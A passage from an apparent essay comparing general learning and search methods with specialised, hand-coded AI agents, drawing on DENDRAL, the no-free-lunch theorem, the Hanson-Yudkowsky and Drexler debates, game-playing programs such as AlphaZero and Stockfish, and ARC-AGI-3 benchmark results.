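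The usual reply is that the range of training data keeps growing, so tasks once unfamiliar become familiar. Millidge adds that networks generalise well from large and reasonably representative data, because the same patterns recur throughout the world. Data can keep up with the number of possible tasks only if the agent learns heuristics that hold across many of them. The number of possible maze layouts, for example, doubles with each added place for a wall, so if each layout needed its own training example, a million times more data would cover only 20 more places.

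Experiments could count against either side. It would be strong evidence against relying on stored heuristics if a network kept failing on new combinations of familiar parts, more varied training didn't help, and the same network succeeded once it could search. The case for search would be weaker if a network answering in one pass did as well on unfamiliar tasks as a search guided by the same network, particularly on tasks that seem to need many steps of lookahead. Vendrov's claim about training needs a separate test, since good answers don't reveal how a network found them. Finding a general search procedure inside an ordinary network trained by gradient descent would count against his claim, however well the network generalised.

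Such tests also require knowing what the network was trained on. If a model was trained on much of the public internet, a supposedly new puzzle may have been in its training data. If AlphaZero's policy network plays well in an unfamiliar position without searching, its skill may come partly from the searches it was trained on.

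## The case for specialised agents and hand-coded knowledge

Researchers who favour specialised agents think that competence comes mostly from knowing a lot about a particular task, and much less from the general method. They differ on where the knowledge should come from. In the 1960s and 1970s programmers wrote it in by hand, whereas later supporters let each agent learn it from data.

### DENDRAL and the knowledge principle

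DENDRAL, a program that a group at Stanford began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound's molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass, and chemists then have to infer which structure would break up that way. The number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the molecule. A hydrocarbon with no rings or double bonds has 75 possible structures if it has 10 carbon atoms, 366,319 if it has 20, and about 4.1 billion if it has 30.

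DENDRAL was built around an algorithm that listed every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms exactly once. Rules from chemistry then narrowed the list. For example, single bonds generally break more readily than double bonds, which makes some explanations of a fragment much more likely than others. DENDRAL therefore searched at run time, but Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, credited its power largely to the chemical knowledge that controlled the search and evaluated the results.

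Getting that knowledge into the program was slow. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recount in *DENDRAL* that the team showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, who could see how stupid it was. They asked him what he knew about the problem that was missing from the program, and a chemist from his laboratory then worked with Buchanan almost daily to turn this kind of expertise into rules. The team kept the rules in a separate knowledge base, so they could edit them without rewriting the code that applied them.

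Edward Feigenbaum championed the knowledge principle, which generalises from this experience. It holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of its specific knowledge of its field, and that a simple method of inference is enough to use that knowledge. Most researchers at the time attributed intelligence to reasoning power instead. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum cited several programs that performed at expert level in science and medicine.

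DENDRAL's builders chose to stop looking for general principles of problem-solving, and they succeeded while general systems such as Newell and Simon's were proving disappointing. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle which approach is better. The team had picked a fairly narrow problem with a clear measure of success, and the program could only consider hypotheses that took the form of atoms joined by bonds, so it could not have handled the General Problem Solver's example of a traveller in Pittsburgh. The team hoped to gain generality by automating knowledge acquisition, which is much closer to machine learning than to writing rules by hand.

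### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem can look like a proof that general methods must perform worse than specialised ones. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of possible scores. An objective function f gives each candidate a score, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. A search algorithm repeatedly chooses a candidate it hasn't tried, based on the candidates and scores it has seen so far.

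Let d be the sequence of scores that an algorithm has seen after m tries. For any two algorithms a and b, and any d and m, the theorem states that

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f. So if every function counts equally, all search algorithms that never revisit a point have the same average performance, on any measure that depends only on the scores they find. An algorithm that looks for high scores by always moving uphill does no better on average than one that always moves downhill.

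For example, suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, each containing a 0 or a 1. There are eight ways to fill them. One algorithm opens A and then B. Another opens A, then opens B if it found a 1 or C if it found a 0. With either algorithm, each of the results 00, 01, 10 and 11 comes up in two of the eight cases, so both find at least one 1 in six cases. A cleverer rule can't improve on this because knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

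An average over all functions is mostly an average over noise, and real tasks are rarely like noise. If you write each function's scores as a string of bits, fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. In a maze, by contrast, if you can step from one cell to another, their distances from the exit differ by exactly one. Wolpert and Macready agree that real problems are not spread evenly over all functions, but they add that a problem's structure is a reason to prefer a particular algorithm only if the algorithm reflects that structure.

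A later version of the theorem shows how special its conditions are. *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (2004) shows that all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set. Maze distances fail this test because shuffling them could give neighbouring cells distances of 2 and 50 steps from the exit, which is impossible in a maze.

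The theorem also applies only to black-box objectives, so it doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which uses the costs of partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates. A chess program that knows the rules isn't searching a black box either. If the theorem did count against general methods, it would count equally against a team of specialists, because the team together with a rule for choosing among them is just another algorithm. The theorem does show that a successful method must suit its problems, but it doesn't establish whether a programmer or a training process should adapt the method to them, or how many tasks one method can suit.

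### Content against architecture

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long public argument that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, began in 2008. They mainly debated whether a single AI could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. The answer depends partly on what makes a system capable of many things. If a few insights into how to structure a thinking system are enough, one project might find them and pull far ahead. Hanson thought that ability consisted mostly of a vast amount of specific knowledge and skills that someone has to acquire piece by piece.

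In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) cites research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He expected the same of progress in intelligence, because "intelligence" covers practically all mental tasks. Experienced AI researchers had also told him that supposedly new architectures nearly always rearranged old ones. He also cited Doug Lenat, who had built Eurisko, the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He then built CYC, a huge store of hand-entered knowledge. Hanson conceded that CYC still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

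Yudkowsky's most intuitive evidence was that humans dominate chimpanzees despite being closely related to them. Hanson attributed this to culture. Language let humans pass on discoveries precisely, and he thought culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so a small difference between brains could have enormous effects. But this explanation is compatible with human brains being better general learners, because a species has to be good at learning a wide range of things before it can accumulate much culture.

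The argument resumed in 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games or hand-designed features. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself and was stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had more complicated designs. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson. DeepMind had discarded all the Go tactics people had developed over centuries and got a better player. It also hadn't needed a market of specialised suppliers to provide components for Go.

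Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists or fit lines to data, which have long been superhuman at their tasks. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools. He thought one capable system that relied mainly on one tool would be weak evidence either way. The best evidence would come from systems with a very broad range of abilities, and the main example so far, the human brain, is arguably complex.

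Both men treat Go as a special case. Yudkowsky granted that it is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo Zero obviously wasn't a general AI. Its programmers had also supplied the rules. Less than two months later, AlphaZero used much the same method to beat leading specialist programs at chess and shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. So playing Go well didn't require Go knowledge beyond the rules. This seriously weakens the case for hand-coding, but it is little evidence about tasks where an agent can't generate its own experience so easily.

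Language models are a harder case for Hanson. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a simple, standard architecture and a lot of computing power, and beat many kinds of specialised algorithms without further training on the task. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, remembered Hanson's model as implying that deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need custom engineering. But these models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which closely resembles Hanson's "content". He may have been right that broad ability takes a vast amount of specific knowledge, but that is no longer a reason to build specialists if one network can absorb most of that knowledge from text.

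### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a different case for specialisation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects developers to build a growing range of AI services, each performing a bounded task, such as translating a text. Together, these services would eventually cover everything a general agent could do. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", without implying a single agent.

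Unlike Feigenbaum, Drexler doesn't want people to write the knowledge in by hand. His specialised services have narrow tasks but can use broad knowledge; a translation service, for example, might draw on knowledge of the world. Services can also be combined, so a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would contain separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean.

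No existing service will fit a completely new task, but Drexler argues that developing new services is itself a service, which AI systems can increasingly automate. He separates learning from competence. A person who learns to drive does both the learning and the driving, but a company can collect experience from its whole fleet, train one driving system centrally and copy it to every car. With 10,000 cars on the road, the company collects 10,000 hours of experience every hour, and the training cost per car is a ten-thousandth of the total.

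Drexler argues that a general agent would have to fit all the same abilities, plus the ability to develop new ones, inside a single system, and that there is little to gain from doing so. Part of this is true by definition, since any useful agent someone builds would count as one of his services. It is still unclear how long the development service takes to produce something that works. If it needs a week and a new dataset, and a general agent can learn the task from a short explanation, the general agent generalises better in any ordinary sense, even if both can do the task by the following week.

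### Tasks that don't split neatly

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, accepts that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. But he doubts that services can keep up with a unified agent in the long run, because many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts.

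His example is the post he was writing. He needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. It isn't obvious how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the post. If the first service passed on a two-page summary, it would probably leave out details that only turned out to matter halfway through the writing.

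Organisations divide up work like this using memos and meetings. This supports Drexler less than it first appears to, because each member is a general intelligence who can notice when a summary has left something out.

Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others. He doesn't object to modules themselves. Systems that learned their own internal divisions were already outperforming systems with human-designed ones. The mixture-of-experts networks that Drexler mentions also learn their divisions. A learned gate sends each input to a few specialised parts of one large network, and nobody has to decide in advance what each part is for. This design can increase the network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation.

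Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, merging the services would be more efficient, and more efficient still if the merged system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Drexler could reply that services can share components without becoming one agent. That works for something like speech recognition, which has a simple output, but less well for general understanding, which nearly every part of a task may need to draw on.

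Even with a complete set of modules, an overseer has to choose and combine them for an unfamiliar task. Ngo expects this to require a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so the overseer would have many of the abilities that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a division can compete.

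### Specialists built from a general model

Foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, have changed this argument. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, faults the report for neglecting them. The post's author came away from the report picturing companies training a new model from scratch for every task, but acknowledges that Drexler may not have intended this. Drexler's own follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies his framework to large language models and still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

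Sharing one model across many tasks can save compute. Suppose, for illustration, that training a specialist from scratch takes 50 units of compute, while a foundation model takes 1,000 units to train and 1 more to adapt to each task. The shared approach uses less compute in total from the 21st task onwards. At 1,000 tasks it takes 2,000 units, against 50,000 for separate training. The adapted models are still specialists, but much of their competence comes from broad training, so their success supports the case for a general learner at least as much as the case against one.

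Specialisation can still save money when an agent repeats the same step very often. An agent that processes invoices, for example, might use either a large general model at 1 cent per call or a small specialised one at 0.1 cents. If the small model costs $9,000 to build and test, it pays for itself after a million calls. This is a good reason to use small models for routine steps, provided they are accurate enough. The small model doesn't help with invoices in unfamiliar formats, which the agent has to recognise and send to the large model. Hand-written software around a model has the same limitation, since instructions written for one game may be useless in the next.

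## How general methods have fared against specialised game programs

Games allow a direct comparison because a general program and a specialised one can play each other. Most of the famous wins over specialist programs came from general methods that developers retrained for each game, not from a single trained system that plays all of them.

### Playing from the rules alone

The International General Game Playing Competition, which began in 2005, leaves almost no time for training. A program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game, a time limit for preparing and a time limit for each move, which is usually tens of seconds. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, mention checkers on a cylindrical board and nine parallel games of tic-tac-toe. The rules are written in a logical language, which takes fewer than 50 lines to describe ordinary tic-tac-toe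 and several hundred to describe chess. The organisers also scramble the names in the rules (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009, *CADIAPLAYER*), so a program can't recognise a queen by name and apply its programmers' knowledge of the piece.

The early winners searched some moves ahead and then applied an evaluation function, much as Shannon had proposed for chess. Since nobody could write that function in advance, the programs had to derive it from the rules. ClunePlayer, the 2005 winner, started with a few features that matter in many games, such as how many legal moves each side has, and played practice games during the preparation time to set each feature's weight. FluxPlayer, which won in 2006, looked for recurring structures in the rules and scored positions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

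*Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) reports that ClunePlayer's heuristics worked across a wide range of unseen games. But they failed badly in the final game of the 2006 competition, a variant of checkers with forced moves. ClunePlayer put heavy weight on restricting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces, mostly without being able to recapture.

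CadiaPlayer, which Björnsson and Finnsson built at Reykjavik University, won the General Game Playing competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012. In multiplayer games, its 2007 and 2008 versions used an early form of Monte Carlo tree search that played at random to the end of the game instead of evaluating unfinished positions. Random play gives useful information because the side with the better position tends to win more often. In the later and harder part of the 2007 preliminaries, CadiaPlayer scored over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals all scored under 70%. By 2013, according to Genesereth and Björnsson, almost every program in the field used some form of Monte Carlo tree search.

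Much of the benefit came from choosing which moves to simulate. Björnsson and Finnsson compared CadiaPlayer with two simpler versions that lacked the Q + c·√(ln N / n) formula described earlier. In eight games, its average score against them ranged from 75% to 89%. Giving one copy twice as much time to choose moves as another also helped. It scored between 63% and 78% in the four games they tried, and the advantage didn't shrink at longer time limits.

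Random simulations are misleading when a move has only one good reply. In Breakthrough, two players race to get a piece to the far side of the board. Björnsson and Finnsson show a position where Black can push a piece forward and win unless White captures it at once. If White has 20 legal replies and picks one at random, the push succeeds 95% of the time, so it looks strong. The tree search eventually finds the capture, but the random part of each simulation still tends to miss captures like it.

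Their remedy was to record how well each move had done on average, regardless of the position in which it occurred, and to prefer successful moves in later simulations. The program chose move a with probability

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ),

where Q(a) is the move's average result on a scale from 0 to 100, the sum covers all the available moves, and τ was 10. A move averaging 70 was therefore about 7.4 times as likely as one averaging 50. The improved program won 89% of its Breakthrough games against the old one but gained nothing in Connect-4, where few moves are good in most positions. This fits Wentworth's suggestion that an agent can make heuristics when a task arrives and then search with them.

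His other suggestion, relaxing the problem, was less successful. In 2008, Björnsson and Finnsson tried to derive heuristics for single-player puzzles automatically by solving easier versions of each puzzle. The method was too slow and unreliable across different puzzles, and they suspended it during the competition. Simulation was not an adequate substitute on large puzzles, and it also performed poorly in chess-like games where both sides can move for a long time without making progress.

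Programs were also slow to exploit the structure of a game. If a game consists of two independent games with 20 moves available in each, a program that detects this can consider two sets of 20 moves instead of 400 combinations. Researchers had published algorithms for finding such divisions, but by 2013 nobody had used them effectively in the competition. A later program called WoodStock succeeded with a different approach from Monte Carlo search, treating the choice of a move as a problem of satisfying logical constraints.

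In the competition, programs that searched with simulations beat programs that had to derive evaluation functions quickly. These programs played one another, so the results don't show how they would do against good specialised programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called general game-playing systems "comparatively weak" in the paper that presented AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

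### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

AlphaZero was not required to play immediately. Silver and colleagues used the same architecture and settings for its three networks, except for the learning-rate schedule and the amount of random exploration. People had to decide how to represent each game's board and moves to the network, so *Learning to Play* (2026) considers AlphaZero less general than the competition programs, which generate their representations from the rules.

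AlphaZero's main opponent in chess was Stockfish, an open-source program with an evaluation function that experts had written by hand and refined over years of testing. In their first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest, according to Chess.com's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. Critics complained, according to chess24, that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed and ran on an unusual number of processor cores. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, pointed out in a statement that Pineta reposted on the chess site Lichess that this stopped Stockfish from identifying critical moments and spending more time on them, an ability its developers had put much effort into.

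DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under much better conditions. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs. It also had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and tables of perfect play for endgames, according to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

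On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a point. AlphaZero's lead was 100 points in the first match and about 52 in the second, so the complaints about the conditions may have had some merit, although longer games also tend to produce more draws. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings, as well as matches that started from openings the organisers had chosen for the championship.

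AlphaZero still ran on very different hardware from Stockfish. It used four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have used. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. It still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. This is evidence that AlphaZero didn't win simply by searching more positions, but its network did much more computation on each one.

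AlphaZero's training also took a lot of computation. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games for it to learn from. The full nine hours of chess training comes to about 45,000 TPU-hours, and the 13 days of Go training to about 1.6 million. Developers would need a similar amount of computation to train it on any new game, whereas CadiaPlayer could start playing after a few seconds of preparation.

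AlphaZero also won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go it won 61% against AlphaGo Zero, which exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect the rules. AlphaZero did without this advantage so that the same method would work for chess and shogi.

Both sides in the chess match searched at run time, so the result is weak evidence about whether search is better than stored heuristics. AlphaZero challenged the hand-written part of Stockfish, replacing its evaluation function with a neural network and its search algorithm, which had many adaptations to chess, with a general one.

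### Stockfish adopts a neural network

Stockfish's developers replaced the evaluation function and kept the search. On 6 August 2020 they added a small neural network, known as NNUE, that estimates how good a position is. It learned from a moderately deep search's evaluations of millions of positions, so it is another example of amortisation. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of starting again, which lets an ordinary processor run the network quickly.

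The new evaluation roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second, as Sam Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. It still made the program much stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains of 93 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games and 89 in another of 40,000. Both versions used Stockfish's own search and ordinary processors, so this is a fairer comparison of hand-written and learned evaluation than the AlphaZero match.

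Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024. They also worked with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Part of the chess knowledge in Stockfish, the leading specialised program, therefore now comes from a program based on AlphaZero, the general method that beat it.

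DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so Leela is the best available stand-in. Leela won two TCEC titles before Stockfish adopted its neural network, but Stockfish has won every season since mid-2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the scores of its finals, including these:

| Season | Year of final | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
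|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 18 | 2020 | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 |
| 19 | 2020 | Leela | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Stockfish won Season 18 with its hand-written evaluation, a few weeks before it adopted a neural network, so hand-coded chess knowledge was still competitive in 2020. The network did not immediately give Stockfish a much larger margin over Leela, which was also improving. The finals start from set openings, some of which strongly favour one side, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from AlphaZero's match.

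Reckless, the runner-up in 2026, is another specialised chess program. It replaced Leela in the final, a further sign that the most general approach isn't currently the strongest at chess. But the top programs are strong partly because they adopted learned evaluations. Sutton's lesson about hand-coded knowledge holds well for the evaluation function and less well for the rest of the program. Stockfish's search still contains many adaptations to chess, and people still choose its network's inputs. Stockfish 19 gained strength from new inputs describing pairs of pawns.

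### Less popular board games

Specialised programs for other games may be weaker than those for chess, because few games have attracted as much work. Athénan, a program by Quentin Cohen-Solal, uses one learning method for many board games and trains on each by playing against itself. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) reports that the method surpassed Mohex 3HNN at Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Mohex 3HNN was then the best Hex program, and combined a neural network with algorithms and knowledge specific to Hex.

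The method also won five gold medals at the 2020 Computer Olympiad, a tournament covering many games. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) reports that Athénan won 48 gold, 8 silver and 4 bronze medals over five competitions and held the title in 17 games. This is good evidence that one method can beat specialised programs in many games, although a medal also depends on who entered.

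Unlike AlphaZero, Athénan repeatedly extends whichever line of play currently looks best for both sides, to any depth. Richard Korf and David Chickering described this kind of search in 1996, but programmers hardly used it because a poor evaluation function makes the program explore the wrong lines and then misjudge them. The search became useful when it was combined with a learned evaluation function.

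In experiments by Cohen-Solal and Tristan Cazenave, Athénan learned more than 30 times faster than AlphaZero, and matched it in some games even when AlphaZero had 100 times as many graphics cards. These figures come from Athénan's developers, so an independent comparison would be valuable. If the figures are accurate, AlphaZero needed much of its training computation because of its particular method, not because it was general.

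### Atari games and DreamerV3

Researchers rarely have a hand-built specialist program for comparison in Atari video games, so they usually compare learning methods with one another and with human scores on a standard set of 57 games. Two DeepMind systems from 2020, each trained separately on each game, reached very high scores in quite different ways.

MuZero learns a model of the game and searches with it. The model predicts the reward, the value of a situation and the moves worth considering, which are all the search needs, and doesn't reconstruct the screen. MuZero set records for average performance on Atari games. It also matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, although its programmers had not supplied the rules as a model for its search.

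Agent57 learns a family of policies and doesn't plan. Some policies explore widely, others pursue rewards already found, and a separate mechanism selects which to use. It was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that MuZero scored nothing.

An average score across games can hide failures on individual games. A program that scores 60 times the human level on one game and zero on the other 56 still averages slightly more than the human level. MuZero's results show that planning with a learned model can produce excellent scores, but Agent57 reached the human level on more of the games without planning. The two systems differed in too many other ways for this comparison to be a controlled test of planning.

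DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a stronger test of whether a method needs tuning for each kind of task. With the same settings for every task, it outperformed methods that experts had tuned for particular groups of tasks, from Atari to simulated robots. It scored higher than MuZero on Atari with the same amount of play and much less computation. It was also the first system to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

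Like Dreamer 4, DreamerV3 uses its world model only during training, so it doesn't search when it plays. Search still had an advantage when experience was very scarce. With about two hours of play per Atari game, EfficientZero, which descends from MuZero and searches at run time, scored higher than DreamerV3. So the comparisons support general training methods much more clearly than they support either search or stored heuristics.

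### Language models at the chessboard

Large language models come closer to being one trained system for every game, because the same weights can play chess, poker or a game that someone has just described.

In August 2025, Google's Kaggle Game Arena held a chess tournament among eight general-purpose language models, which had to play without help from a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Some of the other models lost games because they repeatedly proposed illegal moves. A chess engine doesn't have this problem because its code generates only legal moves.

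The tournament ranked the models against each other, so it did not measure how far they were behind Stockfish. But a model that needs several attempts to find a legal move is not a serious opponent for an engine that beats every human. The models dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The newer models' improvement at other tasks doesn't show how well they play chess. Measuring that would require games against engines of known strength.

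Such a test would have to specify which tools the model may use. A language model that can run code could write a chess program or simply start Stockfish. That might be the most sensible way to win, and it would support Drexler's picture of services that call on one another, but it would provide very little evidence about whether the model itself had learned to play chess well.

### The cost of staying ahead

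Specialised programs are still ahead in games that many people have worked on for a long time. Chess is the clearest case, and the advantage there now comes as much from engineering as from chess knowledge. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions per second. Its developers also test changes whose effects are too small to show up in a short match. The two tests of the 2020 network took a total of 100,000 games, and the announcement credits 15 people with contributing to the change. Volunteers donate much of the computing time for such tests.

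Other specialised programs use the same learning methods as general-purpose programs, but add a great deal of work on one game. Luo and colleagues give AlphaStar for StarCraft II, OpenAI Five for Dota 2 and Gran Turismo Sophy for motor racing as examples. Each has its own observations, rewards and training setup. Gran Turismo Sophy, for instance, had to learn racing etiquette as well as how to drive fast. This work can produce a very strong player, but it doesn't enable the program to play any other game.

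People can still adapt techniques from one game to another. The neural evaluation that improved Stockfish came from shogi programs, and chess developers modified it for a different board and pieces. This took far less work than inventing it would have, but the shogi programs could not have adapted it to chess themselves.

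## Learning unfamiliar games while playing them

Chess and Go programs are given the rules of the game. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead puts an agent into a small video game without explaining the controls, the objects or how to win. The agent has to work these out by playing, so the benchmark directly tests whether a system can build a useful abstraction at run time.

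### The games and the scoring

The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can use up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, and the game waits for each action. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that some shapes enclose others and that things fall. They leave out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so an agent can't rely on facts it has read elsewhere, such as that keys open doors.

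The designers also check that the games differ enough from one another. They compare the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter, they consider the games too similar. For example, if the separate programs take 300 lines each, a joint program of 300 lines or fewer would rule out the pair. This limits how much a stored rule from one game can help with another, although all the games share a format and the same basic ideas.

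The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. This is a demanding standard. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, which is what someone would get by taking about 44% more actions than the baseline on every level. To save money, the Foundation also planned to stop agents at five times the human count. Under that limit, the slowest possible solution to a level would earn 4%.

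The score counts only actions that affect the game. Like Chollet's definition of intelligence, it excludes computation and doesn't require search. An agent can therefore search inside its own model of the game without penalty, but is penalised for trial and error in the game itself.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

People solved all 135 games without instructions, but no leading AI model reached 1% at the launch. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0%.

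ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays from two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. One common failure was that a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. In a hypothetical example, an agent might correctly notice that a key rotates a shape, then spend the whole level rotating it to fill gaps when the aim is to match a pattern in the corner. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones such as Tetris and Breakout. In these cases, stored knowledge harmed the models' play by giving them a wrong idea that they failed to drop.

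Scores rose quickly over the summer. They depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The Foundation uses its own Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. It has also tested some models with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the model developer's features for managing memory.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
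|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | not reported |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

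The June score comes from Karten's *Continual Harness*, the July scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the scores up to September are for the semi-private set, games that the Foundation doesn't publish but has to show to outside companies' models to test them.

The Foundation runs an annual competition in which entrants must submit open-source systems that can run offline. It announced its December results on the 4th. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, followed by Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model team with 71.16% and a team from Nvidia with 59.30%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. These figures come from a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and deserve a little caution because Faisal dates an earlier count of competition papers to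 the wrong year. However, the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, is consistent with his account of the competition.

### Why keeping the reasoning matters

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations. Scores with the two setups differed by about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 48 for Gemini 4 Argon.

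OpenAI had looked into the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, and pictures make up nearly all of the text, so the limit leaves room for roughly 42. An agent could easily lose both the evidence for a rule and its conclusion before it finished the game.

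Suppose an agent concludes after a dozen moves that it can push blocks only while standing on a blue cell. If its note reads "pushed block left", the note is true but leaves out the condition. On the next level the agent will try to push a block from a red cell, fail, and start guessing why.

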